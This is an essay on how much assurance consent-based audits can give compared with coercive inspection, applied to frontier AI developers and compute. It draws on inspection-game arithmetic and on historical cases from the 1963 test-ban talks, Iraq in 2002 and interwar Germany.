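# How much assurance audits by consent can give about AI developers and compute, compared with coercive inspection

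## What assurance, consent and coercion mean in an inspection

In an inspection, outsiders check whether a party is following a rule or whether its declarations about itself are true. Inspectors visit sites, read records, take measurements and question staff. States have inspected one another's missiles and reactors for decades, and there are now proposals for similar checks on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the hardware they use. Some inspections happen because the inspected party agreed to them, and others because of force or the threat of it. People often assume that inspectors learn more when they can force their way in than when they need permission. Testing that assumption requires distinguishing how much confidence an inspection gives from how much force backs it.

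A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The company makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialized chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers using a large body of data. The chips sit in data centers, which are big buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. In the field, "compute" means the chips and the data centers together.

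Outsiders want to inspect AI developers for several reasons. Brundage and colleagues point out that users, insurers, investors and policymakers live with the consequences of AI systems but can see little of how a company builds, tests or guards them. Governments also worry about each other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes concern about an arms race between major powers, which trusted ways of checking claims might help to ease. The Board thinks compute is one of the most promising places to check, because chips are physical and countable, large clusters are hard to hide, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Looking inside a model is much harder, even for its own developer. This has led to interest in workload verification, which means checking what a set of chips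 did, for example that it did not train a large model.

### Assurance as a change in probability

Assurance is how far an inspection that finds nothing wrong justifies believing that nothing is wrong. It never reaches certainty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, says in its glossary of inspection terms that absolute assurance is impossible, so it aims for "credible" assurance. Auditors use the word a little more broadly, to mean their confidence in any conclusion, good or bad. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of assurance for AI companies, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

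Put as arithmetic, assurance is the drop in the probability of a violation once the inspectors come back with nothing. Two numbers fix it. One is the prior, p, the probability of a violation before anyone looked. The other is the detection probability, d, the chance that the inspection would find a violation if there were one. Suppose also that there are no false alarms, so inspectors never report a violation where none exists. A clean result can then come about because there is no violation, with probability 1 − p, or because there is one and the inspectors missed it, with probability p(1 − d). The probability that a violation remains after a clean result is

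p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If 100 of 1,000 companies break a rule, the prior probability that a company is in violation is 10 percent. Inspectors with a detection probability of 80 percent catch 80 of the violators and miss 20. They issue 920 clean reports, 20 of them to violators, so a company with a clean report still has about a 2.2 percent chance of being in violation. With a detection probability of 30 percent, that chance is 70 in 970, or about 7.2 percent. With 95 percent, it is 5 in 905, or about 0.6 percent.

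The weak inspection lowers the estimate only from 10 percent to 7.2 percent, though its report may read exactly like the strong inspection's.

The prior matters just as much, and observers can reasonably hold different priors. A rival who starts out thinking a violation is as likely as not will, after the same clean result at 80 percent detection, still put the chance at about 17 percent. To lower that estimate to 2.2 percent, the inspectors would need a detection probability of nearly 98 percent. An inspection that satisfies a friendly regulator may therefore fail to satisfy a hostile government, even when both reason correctly.

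The calculation so far assumes no false alarms. If inspectors instead wrongly accuse one innocent company in ten, the share of cleared companies that are guilty rises only from 2.2 to 2.4 percent. Accusations become much less reliable, since only 80 of the 170 accused companies are guilty.

Repeated inspections improve the odds of detection if they are independent, meaning that each visit has a fresh chance of finding the violation. If each inspection has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, five independent inspections have a combined chance of about 83 percent. But if the violation is in a building that no visit ever covers, the fifth team is no more likely to find it than the first.

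Inspectorates plan with detection probabilities and always tie them to a violation of a stated size, because a detection probability means very little without one. The IAEA may set a required probability of detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a given period. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can no longer be ruled out (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example). Another IAEA example is a check on fresh reactor fuel with a 50 percent probability of detecting gross defects. A good chance of being caught should also lower the prior probability of a violation, since some would-be violators will not try. The IAEA expects this deterrent effect to grow with its ability to detect violations, but calls it essentially impossible to quantify.

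### Correct declarations and complete ones

Most inspections begin with a declaration, a list of what the inspected party says it has. The declaration is correct if what it contains is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing the party should have declared. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) said that under its broadest agreements with states it has the right and the obligation to verify both correctness and completeness.

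Correctness is easier to check than completeness because the declaration tells inspectors where to go. They visit the declared store, count the containers, weigh a sample and compare the results with the records. To check completeness, they have to search the whole country, or the whole company, for something that may not exist. For a long time the IAEA concentrated on declared material at declared sites. It began a program to strengthen its checks on completeness in 1993, after undeclared material and activities were discovered at undeclared locations in some states with safeguards agreements.

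Under the formula, a gap in completeness can greatly reduce the assurance a clean result gives. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a violation at a declared site and a 10 percent chance of finding one anywhere else. If a violator is equally likely to use either, the overall detection probability is 45 percent, and a clean result lowers the probability of a violation from 10 percent to about 5.8 percent. But violators know where the inspectors go. If they always work elsewhere, a clean result lowers the probability only to 9.1 percent, and the high detection rate at declared sites contributes nothing to that reduction.

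The Arms Control Association's *On-Site Inspections*, a research paper on the history of such visits, states that inspections can prove that something existed but never that something is absent. A single visit shows only what is at one location at one time. The paper does not treat this as a reason to give up on inspections, which can still greatly lower the estimated probability that something is hidden. Confidence about a whole country builds up from many visits, from interviews and defectors, and from national technical means, which are a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and intercepted signals. To address the completeness problem, some treaties add the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request.

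AI companies present the same difficulty, though it depends less on location. A developer keeps many models at once, including internal research versions, previews for partners and variants for single customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that the flagship product is under good control but miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The audit would then give a false picture of the company as a whole.

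### The degrees between free consent and force

A consent-based audit takes place because the inspected party agreed to it, by invitation, contract or treaty. A coercive inspection is imposed on a party that did not freely agree, and is backed by penalties, sanctions or military force. There are many degrees of pressure between an invitation and military force.

In the late 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union each invited the other to visit certain radar installations to clear up doubts about their arms agreements. The Arms Control Association notes that such visits generally lack detailed legal arrangements.

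When AI developers give outside assessors access to non-public information, they typically do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

In treaty inspections, states agree on the procedures beforehand, often in great detail. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the parties carried out 851 inspections in 13 years.

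Under domestic law, a tax or factory inspector does not need a firm's consent. A firm that refuses inspection faces a fine or prosecution, and its only realistic way to avoid inspection is to leave the jurisdiction or the business.

**Ceasefire terms.** A beaten state accepts inspectors as part of the price of ending a war, as Iraq did in 1991.

**Occupation.** The victor holds the territory and searches it without asking anyone.

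Some cases fall between consent and coercion. A government that accepts ceasefire terms has agreed in a legal sense, and a company may have lobbied for the law that now binds it. Consent is therefore better judged by what would have happened if the party had refused at the time than by whether it signed. A government that would have been bombed again if it had refused did not agree freely.

Whether consent is freely given is separate from how easily it can be withdrawn. Revocable consent is agreement that the inspected party can withdraw at any step without serious consequences. Binding consent is agreement given in advance, by treaty or contract, that has serious consequences if withdrawn. A state can freely join a treaty that is very hard to leave, so consent may be free at the start and binding afterwards. A contract can create either kind of consent, depending on what it provides for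 a party that stops cooperating. The difference matters for assurance because a party with something to hide can withdraw revocable consent just before the inspectors would find it.

Even after a state accepts inspections under a binding treaty, some access still requires its further agreement. In routine inspections under the IAEA's broadest agreements, inspectors have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the relevant records. If they want wider access through a special inspection, the IAEA and the state first consult, and access to additional places comes "in agreement with the State".

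Inspectors may draw an adverse inference, treating an unexplained refusal of access as evidence against the party that refuses. The IAEA lists obstacles to inspectors' access among the ways a state might conceal a diversion. But an innocent party may also refuse access to protect its secrets. The usual answer is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors check one agreed claim without seeing unrelated secrets. Under the IAEA's version, a state can ask for arrangements to protect commercial or security-sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still do the work needed to give credible assurance about the site.

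### Getting in and punishing

People often conflate two forms of coercive power, the power to enter a site and the power to punish what inspectors find there. The Arms Control Association complains that critics confuse the effectiveness of inspections with the effectiveness of the response to them. If inspectors report a violation, the inspection has worked, even if governments do nothing about it.

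The power to enter raises d in the formula. The power to punish mainly affects p, by making a violation less attractive, and it doesn't help an inspection detect one unless the punishment is for refusing entry. An inspector can have either power without the other. An auditor under contract might be able to read everything in a company but have no sanction beyond a critical report. A government with severe sanctions ready against a rival might have to rely on satellites because it has no way to enter the rival's facilities.

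The threat of punishment can even make a party less willing to admit inspectors. The harsher the penalty for what inspectors might find, the more a guilty party gains by keeping them out, and a party that expects to be punished whatever it does has no reason to let them in. A coercer therefore also needs to commit to not punishing a party that complies. (Writers on coercion call this commitment "assurance" too, but it is different from the assurance an inspection gives.) A related fear shaped Soviet policy for years. In 1948 the Soviet representative at the United Nations, Jacob Malik, said it would be folly to disclose everything and then watch others invent conditions for dropping disarmament.

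### How much assurance is enough

No formula determines how small the remaining probability must be to be acceptable. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, two governments disagreed about that threshold.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were trying to ban nuclear tests. Explosions in the atmosphere could be detected from far away, but underground tests could look like earthquakes on the instruments of the time, so the Western side wanted the right to visit a number of suspicious sites each year. According to a chronology in Time, Moscow proposed three inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. In November 1961 the Soviets stopped accepting any inspections. They returned to the idea in December 1962, apparently because of a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Soviet officials believed the American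 negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four visits a year, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. By February 1963 Washington had reduced its demand to seven, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept no more than three.

In April 1963 President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, sent Khrushchev a joint letter, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). They wrote that the gap over the number of inspections reflected "two different lines of reasoning" but "should not be impossible to resolve", and they suggested a quota spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report, said the West was believed to be proposing 30 inspections in seven years, a little over four a year. The two sides did not agree on a quota. In July the American envoy, Averell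 Harriman, reported that Khrushchev had withdrawn even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. Khrushchev could revoke his consent because no treaty bound him to it. The treaty that the three governments signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

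A writer in War on the Rocks reads both figures, three visits and seven, as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. The record mostly supports this reading. The Western figure fell by almost two thirds in two and a half years, and Kennedy's own advisers disagreed about how many visits were necessary. Science also played a part. Washington held that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, while The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that advances in seismology had made American insistence on visits look unwarranted. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought that automatic seismic stations could not replace visits because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes.

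Seismologists could in principle calculate the chance of finding a hidden test for any given number of visits. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 50 doubtful events a year and inspectors choose which to visit at random. If one of the events is a hidden test, three visits have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven have a 14 percent chance. If five are tests, the chances of finding at least one are about 28 and 55 percent. Whether seven visits are much better than three depends on whether a single small test would be militarily dangerous or only a whole series would, which seismologists can't determine from seismic data.

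The Soviets also saw inspections as a spying risk that the Americans did not face. Harriman recalled Khrushchev comparing him to a cat that promised to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. Khrushchev considered more than three inspections a year to be spying. The War on the Rocks article predicts the same bargaining over any limit on AI training runs, because the records that would show a run is within the limit could also reveal how a laboratory works and how quickly a state can mobilize its chips.

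## The argument that more coercive power gives more assurance

Kennedy and Macmillan could not make Khrushchev accept inspectors, so they gave up on banning the tests that needed them. It is natural to think that with more power to compel him, they could have had more confidence in Soviet compliance. Written out in steps, the reasoning has four premises:

1. A clean finding is worth only as much as the detection probability behind it.
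2. Detection depends on access.
3. A party with something to hide withholds access when it can.
4. The power to compel takes that choice away.

If all four claims are true, assurance rises with coercive power, so an inspection by consent always gives less assurance than a coercive one. All four are plausible, but each is weaker than it looks.

### What stands behind a clean finding

The arithmetic of clean results supports most of the first premise, since a clean report gives more assurance when the inspectors had a better chance of finding a violation. The word "only" is harder to defend, because the prior probability of a violation also matters, and coercive power can lower it by deterring violations. The standard way to work out what deterrence requires is the inspection game, a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that might break the rules. Serious work on these games began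 in the early 1960s, when the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers that work and later applications to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out a basic version. A state can comply, which earns it nothing and costs it nothing, or it can violate. It gains g if the violation goes undetected and loses L if the inspectors catch it. With a detection probability of d, the average payoff from violating is

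(1 − d)g − dL.

This is negative, so that complying is the better choice, when

d > g/(g + L).

If the gain is 1 and the loss is 0.25, the state complies only when the detection probability is above 80 percent. If the loss is 4, anything above 20 percent is enough.

The power to enter therefore raises d, and the power to punish lowers the threshold that d has to reach. If the gain is 1, the loss is 0.25 and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, the state in the model will violate. It will comply if a coercer either forces enough access to raise the chance of detection to 85 percent, or keeps it at 50 percent and raises the loss to 4.

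The two remedies don't give equal assurance, because outsiders have to guess at g and L, and a ruler may want a weapon far more than they suppose. Punishment therefore gives assurance only to people who are confident that they understand the other side's motives. Suppose an observer still sees a 10 percent chance that the state is violating despite the incentives. A clean report should lower that to 1.6 percent if the inspectors have an 85 percent chance of detecting a violation, but only to 5.3 percent if they have a 50 percent chance.

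In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which two countries agree to pause frontier AI development, but each could secretly continue. A country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't find out in time, and 1.0 if the other side does find out and restarts its own program. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so the threshold for deterring it is a 32 percent chance of detection. A pause could hold at that level, but as Gan points out, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The observer who starts with a 10 percent estimate that a country is cheating would lower it only to about 7 percent after a clean result. Gan assumes these payoffs rather than estimating them, but the gap between deterring a violation and being able to find one doesn't depend on the particular numbers.

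Heavier punishment can even lead inspectors to check less. Avenhaus works through ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where a passenger has no reason to dodge the fare once the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. If the city doubles the fine, it needs only half as many checks. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a paper on AI systems that audit other AI systems, calls the general result the "paradox of penalties". When inspections are costly and each side picks its best response to the other, a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections, while the rate of violations depends only on the inspector's own costs and benefits. A clean finding then gives less assurance, because detection has fallen but the rate of violations has not. In laboratory experiments, higher punishment does reduce inspection, but would-be offenders respond to the penalty more than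 the theory predicts.

Inspectors can avoid the paradox by committing to a random schedule in advance. The mathematician Melvin Dresher devised a game in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and the inspected party can count the visits already made. Suppose the inspector has one visit for two weeks, and the party loses as much if caught cheating as it gains if not caught. The solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) implies that the inspector should visit in the first week with a probability of one third and otherwise wait for the second, because a first-week visit leaves the second week free for cheating. If the inspector publicly commits to this lottery, the party behaves legally while a visit remains and cheats only in the second week if the visit has already been used, which happens one time in three. A company could accept such a schedule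 by contract, without coercion, provided it also gave up the right to choose the date or postpone the visit.

### Detection without a response

The calculations so far assume that someone actually imposes the loss L. In "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, Fred Iklé, who later headed the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, complained that the disarmament debate was all about how to detect violations and hardly about what to do next. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), his memorandum for the research institute RAND, had already argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more from the violation than they will lose from the consequences.

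Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, reviews the argument. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short, and he thought an injured government might let a violation pass to protect policies it cared about more. He divided military responses into restorative and punitive ones. A restorative response only returns the injured side to where it would have been without the agreement. A violator who expects nothing worse can think, in Iklé's phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the inspection game this means that L is zero, and no detection probability short of certainty will deter. A punitive response, such as an arms build-up, leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. It also costs the punisher money and exposes it to risk, which is why Iklé doubted that democracies would go through with it.

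The detection rate needed to deter violations rises sharply if governments often fail to punish the violations they detect. Suppose the penalty is 4 and the gain is 1, so that 20 percent detection would be enough if every detected violation were punished. If governments impose the penalty in only one detected case in four and otherwise let the violator keep its gain, the threshold rises to 80 percent. If they impose it in fewer than one detected case in five, even certain detection doesn't deter.

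Roberts argues that by 2001 governments had far more means of dealing with violators than Iklé foresaw, including a UN Security Council that acted as a court of last resort. But the United States had also lost credibility with its allies by making accusations it could not substantiate, and governments that doubt the evidence are unlikely to join in punishing anyone. How to respond to a detected violation is still an open question in work on AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement for international AI agreements, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify the response.

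Iklé's point about deterrence also affects assurance. If nobody will act on a violation, violations become more likely, so there is more doubt for a clean report to remove.

### Access and knowing where to look

The case for access is strongest for things that can't be observed from outside. Satellite images can show a building going up, but reading the documents in it, questioning the staff or taking a sample from a pipe requires access. Kennedy's science adviser likewise did not think seismic stations could replace visits.

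But detection requires more than access. Inspectors have to pick the right place, get in, and recognize what they see, and the probability of detection is the product of the probabilities of these three steps. Suppose a violator has hidden a workshop in one of 1,000 buildings, and the inspectors, who would recognize it if they saw it, have time to visit 50. With a right to enter every building, they have a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the violator can turn them away half the time, the chance falls to 2.5 percent. Now suppose a defector has narrowed the search to 100 buildings. The chance is then 50 percent with a right of entry and 25 percent without one. The right of entry adds 25 percentage points when inspectors have a good tip and 2.5 when they don't.

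Jonathan Tucker, a former UN inspector in Iraq, spoke about this at an October 2002 briefing, published as the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*. He said that Iraq was about the size of California, with many places to hide weapons, and that inspectors could be effective only to the extent that they knew where to look. For that they needed intelligence from other governments, and aircraft and analysts of their own. Inspectors can also detect a good deal without entering a site. Tucker's colleagues had inferred an undeclared weapons program by comparing foreign suppliers' sales records with what Iraq admitted using.

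So access matters most at the end of a search. Before that, coercive power helps only if it brings inspectors more information, and it may instead reduce the information they get.

### Who withholds access

A violator gains much more from keeping inspectors out than an innocent party does, at least if the inspectors are about to find something. Keeping them out replaces a penalty of L with the violation's gain of g, so it is worth g + L to the violator. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, that is five times the gain from the violation itself. An innocent party only avoids some trouble and perhaps protects some secrets.

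Even an honest party will agree to only so much monitoring. In Gan's example, each country refuses monitoring that costs it more than it gains from the agreement. On his figures, the most that both would pay for gives about a 49 percent chance of catching a secret program within a year, which is the time the other side has to respond. That is enough to deter a secret program, but getting to 95 percent would take about four and a half times as much monitoring, and both countries would rather race than pay for it. Gan counts only money and effort, and including the security risk of letting a rival look around would lower the limit further. An inspector who doesn't need consent doesn't face this limit, though someone still has to pay for the inspection.

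Refusal is an unreliable sign of guilt, which weakens the premise. Innocent parties also refuse, because they have legitimate secrets or expect the inspectors to pass on what they learn. Guilty parties sometimes let inspectors in because refusing looks suspicious and may have other consequences, or because they think they have hidden things well. At the October briefing, Jessica Mathews, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, said that inspections in Iraq had worked at first partly because Saddam Hussein believed he could hide his weapons. An overconfident violator may give inspectors more access than a frightened innocent party would.

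A party can also give up the choice to refuse inspection by giving binding consent before it has anything to hide. This blurs the line between consent and coercion, because the consequences of refusing later are themselves a form of pressure. But it means that inspectors don't need military force to make refusal difficult.

### The Carnegie plan for inspections backed by an army

In August 2002 Mathews proposed an inspection system that made full use of both channels of coercive power. International inspectors had been absent from Iraq for nearly four years, and the Bush administration was threatening to overthrow Saddam. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002) offered "coercive inspections" as a middle way between war and doing nothing. The papers in this collection grew out of discussions with former inspectors, military officers and regional experts.

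Under the plan, the Security Council would create a mostly American Inspections Implementation Force, with armored cavalry, air-mobile troops, fighter aircraft and constant aerial surveillance. Nobody would negotiate with Iraq over the dates, length or manner of the visits. The force would be strong enough to get inspectors into any site at any time. Just before a visit, it would ban Iraqi flights and military vehicles from an area wide enough to conceal which site was the target. If Iraq refused, or kept obstructing, the penalty would be the end of the regime. Mathews reasoned that Saddam would never willingly give up his weapons, but wanted even more to stay in power.

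The record of unarmed teams illustrates the case for this kind of power. In September 1991, Iraqi officials took back weapons documents that UN inspectors had boxed and loaded into a vehicle. Robert Gallucci, a former deputy head of the UN inspectorate, told the October briefing that Iraq would have to use more violence to stop an inspection backed by a larger force, which would make any obstruction an unmistakable trigger for invasion.

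Tucker disliked the idea of soldiers at the site because he thought it could endanger the inspectors. He also pointed out that people "generally won't talk with a gun pointed at their head, at least not freely". He wanted the troops nearby in the region instead. The Carnegie plan had already partly addressed these concerns by letting the civilian head of the inspectorate decide which visits needed an escort, and it accepted that some interviews would go better without one. But witnesses may hold back even without an escort. Asked at the briefing how inspectors could prove that nothing was left, Mathews answered that Iraq had many places to hide things but fewer people who were essential to its programs, so inspectors could follow the people. This approach depends on scientists and technicians, who may say less if they think their answers could start a war.

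Losing informants can outweigh better access. In an invented example, inspectors with willing informants have a 40 percent chance of learning the right site and can enter half the places they ask to see, so their chance of detection is 20 percent. If soldiers get them in everywhere, but frightened staff stop talking and the chance of learning the right site drops to 15 percent, the chance of detection falls to 15 percent. Greater access doesn't help if the chance of learning the right site falls by a larger factor than access rises.

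Severe penalties also make concealment more valuable to a party that has decided to violate. Cutting the probability of detection by ten percentage points is worth a tenth of g + L to the violator. If the gain g is 1, that is 0.125 when the penalty L is 0.25 and 0.5 when L is 4, so the violator will spend up to four times as much on hiding. Severe penalties will therefore deter some governments but make the others harder to catch.

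Everyone on the panel who spoke about Iraq's incentives agreed that threats would not be enough. Gallucci and Mathews both said that Iraq had to believe it would be invaded if it refused and would not be invaded if it complied. Tucker said that without a promise of survival Saddam had no long-term reason to cooperate. This is the promise of relief, and a version of the inspection game with false alarms shows how much depends on it. If a complying party still has a probability a of being punished, and loses F when that happens, the threshold rises to

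(g + aF)/(g + L).

If a party gains 1 from a violation and faces a penalty of 4 when caught, inspectors need a detection probability above 20 percent to deter it. If an innocent party also has a 10 percent chance of losing 2, the threshold rises to 24 percent. If the party expects the full penalty whatever it does, the threshold is 100 percent and no inspection can make it comply.

The Carnegie plan required Washington to renounce unilateral military action for as long as inspections were working. It also let Washington keep saying that it wanted Saddam gone, noting that regime change in Cuba had been declared American policy for more than forty years. That comparison was unlikely to reassure a ruler with several brigades on his border. The troops needed to make the threat of force believable also undermined the promise not to attack, and the plan's only guarantees of that promise were steady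 American statements and the involvement of the Security Council.

### Why coerced and consenting cases are hard to compare

Comparing how much coerced and consensual inspections found, or how often they were right, would not isolate the effect of coercion, because governments don't impose it at random. Gallucci called Iraq "a very special case" that had shown itself hostile to inspections, and Tucker noted that it had invaded two neighbors, lost a war and broken a series of Security Council resolutions. States that invite inspectors in are different, and many of them probably have nothing to hide.

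The table shows what this does to a comparison. It assumes 100 inspected states in each row, with no false alarms.

| Inspected states | In violation beforehand | Detection probability | Violations found | Chance of a violation after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting | 5% | 60% | 3 | 2.1% |
| Coerced, equally good inspectors | 50% | 60% | 30 | 28.6% |
| Coerced, better inspectors | 50% | 90% | 45 | 9.1% |

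The number of violations found and the number of clean reports that later prove wrong both depend mostly on who was inspected. In the first two rows the inspectors are equally good, but those using coercion find ten times as many violations, which makes coercion look much more effective. They also issue more clean reports that later prove wrong, which makes coercion look worse than consent. This is true even of the better coercive inspectors in the last row.

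Inspectors create the same pattern when they choose where to look. Avenhaus reports that when violators gain more in some places than in others, the best strategy is to inspect those places more, and violators concentrate there too. Heavy inspection and frequent violations can therefore occur together even when the inspectors are doing their job well.

Studies of noncompliance also can't show how often inspectors miss a violation, because they cover only violations that someone discovered. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the American defense research institute NIPP, tries to answer Iklé's question from four cases: the Versailles restrictions on Germany, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Such cases can show how governments react to a violation they know about, but they leave out undiscovered violations and states that complied quietly.

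The best available remedy is to compare periods of more and less coercion within one country, since its motives and secrets will vary less over time than they do between countries. Even then, the coercer may have tightened the inspections because it had learned something new. Telling a true clean report from a successful deception also requires later evidence, such as captured archives, an occupation or the confessions of former officials.

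### What the historical cases would have to show

If a clean finding gives assurance only through the inspection's chance of detecting a violation, then clean reports that later proved false should come mainly from inspections with little chance of finding the violation, and observers should have had no other good reason to believe the state was complying. The premise is too strong if fear of punishment or a change of policy had made a state comply and outsiders could have known it.

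The claim that detection depends on access needs support from cases in which inspectors found important violations on site that they would have missed from outside. It would be weaker if the main discoveries came from defectors, trade records or satellites, and the visits only confirmed them.

If guilty parties withhold access, refusals and delays should cluster around places where there was something to find. The record counts against the claim if parties with nothing left to hide obstructed inspectors just as stubbornly, or if violators let inspectors in and relied on concealment.

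The claim that the power to compel gives more assurance needs the most evidence. It requires that the same party, with much the same things to hide, would hide them less successfully under coercion than when it could refuse. Better access would have to outweigh any extra concealment or reluctance among staff to talk that the coercion caused. When inspectors with that power found nothing, they should also usually have been right, and outsiders should have had good grounds to believe them.

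## Inspection of Germany after its defeat in 1918

Germany between the wars comes close to a comparison, within one country, of military limits with and without coercive inspection. From 1920 to 1927, Allied inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere in the country. Then they left, although the limits stayed in force until Hitler repudiated them in 1935 and 1936. The Allies occupied Germany and captured its files in 1945, so historians can compare what the inspectors found with what Germany was doing.

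When the First World War ended in November 1918, the German army was beaten but still in good order, and the arms factories of the Ruhr were intact. *From Versailles to Baghdad* (Tanner, 1992) explains that Allied forces would have suffered heavy losses if they had tried to occupy the whole country. The Allies decided to control German arms by treaty instead. The Treaty of Versailles limited the army to 100,000 volunteers and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. It also abolished the General Staff, the army's central planning body. The inspections that followed were coercive, because Germany had almost no say in these terms and Allied troops stayed in the Rhineland, in the west of the country.

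### Inspectors who depended on the inspected

Article 205 of the treaty entitled inspectors to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable (U.S. State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). Separate commissions dealt with the army, the navy and aircraft. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, was based in Berlin and had sections for manpower, armaments and fortifications. By Tanner's count, it made 33,381 visits in 39 and a half months of active inspection, about 28 a day.

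The Allied control commission had a staff of 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men, according to Burns and Urquidi's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. J. H. Morgan, a British general who served on the commission and later wrote a memoir, thought this was far too few.

The commission could inspect Germany's disarmament but could not enforce it. Germany itself had to list its depots and arms factories, deliver surplus weapons to places the commission chose, and supply the labor to break them up while Allied officers watched. If a German official refused to cooperate, the inspectors could only report him to higher Allied bodies, which then decided whether to pressure his government.

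Visits also depended on German liaison officers. Burns and Urquidi describe how these officers delayed inspections by warning that the inspectors might be attacked, or avoided questions by saying they needed higher authority to answer. Sometimes the liaison officer failed to appear, which gave the German in charge of the site an excuse to keep the inspectors out. The naval commission complained in 1920 that liaison officers were "undoubtedly parties to the concealment of war material". Even the drivers were German, according to *Momentous Transition*, Time's report on the commission's last days. The Germans would therefore often have known where the inspectors were going, which made the right to go anywhere at any time less useful than it sounds.

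The obstruction was not constant. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles in Ingolstadt and Passau in the autumn of 1922, but General Francis Bingham, the British head of the armaments section, said the work had otherwise gone smoothly and gave the Germans some of the credit.

Coercion did not stop Germans from talking to inspectors, at least when there was a reward. The commission offered anyone who led it to hidden weapons up to 2.5 percent of the weapons' value, with a limit of 10,000 marks, from funds that the German government had to advance. The commission claimed that denunciations gave it a nearly perfect information system, though Tanner adds that they did nothing to improve relations at the sites.

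### Counting weapons without a starting figure

The treaty came into force in January 1920, nearly seven months after Germany signed it. In the meantime hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands, and Germany destroyed others with no inspectors to count them. The commission never got a reliable figure for what Germany had owned at the armistice. It also had to decide for itself what counted as war material. Morgan wondered whether field kitchens and trucks did, and Bingham found that sporting rifles and military rifles were made on practically the same machines.

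The commission still oversaw the destruction of a huge number of weapons. Hansard (1922), the record of the British Parliament, gives its totals for July 1922 as 33,410 guns and barrels, 87,351 machine guns and 4,369,330 rifles and carbines. The New York Times had reported much higher figures in May, including 5,855,000 rifles. The rifle counts may differ because the newspaper included weapons destroyed before the inspectors came.

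In July 1922 the commission believed that Germany had surrendered all its important stocks, and that only a "negligible number" of weapons might still be hidden. Less than three months later, the Allied governments told Germany that it had not finished surrendering its surplus and had not handed over its armistice figures. Without those figures, the inspectors could not use the number of rifles destroyed to work out how many were left. They could check that Germany's deliveries were correct, but had no good way to tell whether anything was missing.

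### What Germany hid and what the inspectors knew

Some weapons stayed in secret stores. Inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimeter guns in one factory in Saxony. Private militias held many more arms. One of the largest, the Orgesch, was thought to have 320,000 members in April 1921, with 240,000 rifles and 2,780 machine guns. The army trained short-term recruits in addition to the soldiers it was legally allowed, and in 1925 the commission estimated that at least 180,000 men were under arms. Offices with other names continued the work of the General Staff.

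The most ambitious violations took place outside Germany, where the inspectors had no right of entry. In March 1922 the German army signed a preliminary contract for the German company Junkers to build aircraft in the Soviet Union. The German and Soviet armies later worked together on tanks at Kazan, poison gas at Saratov and pilot training at Lipetsk. The German navy also subsidized a submarine design firm in The Hague, though Burns and Urquidi doubt that this broke the treaty.

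Burns and Urquidi conclude from later research in captured German documents that the inspection commissions uncovered every significant infraction from 1920 to 1922 and missed no important evasion from 1923 to 1927, though they missed many details. They concede that other violations may be missing from the documents because people who violate treaties avoid recording them.

Their conclusion is also too generous about the work in the Soviet Union. The same study lists this work among the activities the commissions did not uncover at the time, and says the Allies did not know about the arrangements of 1920 to 1922. Tanner writes that there were early signs of cooperation between the two armies but that the inspectors could not find hard evidence. The cooperation became public in December 1926, when German Social Democrats leaked it to the Manchester Guardian. This was a failure of detection,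 and more power to enter German factories would probably not have prevented it.

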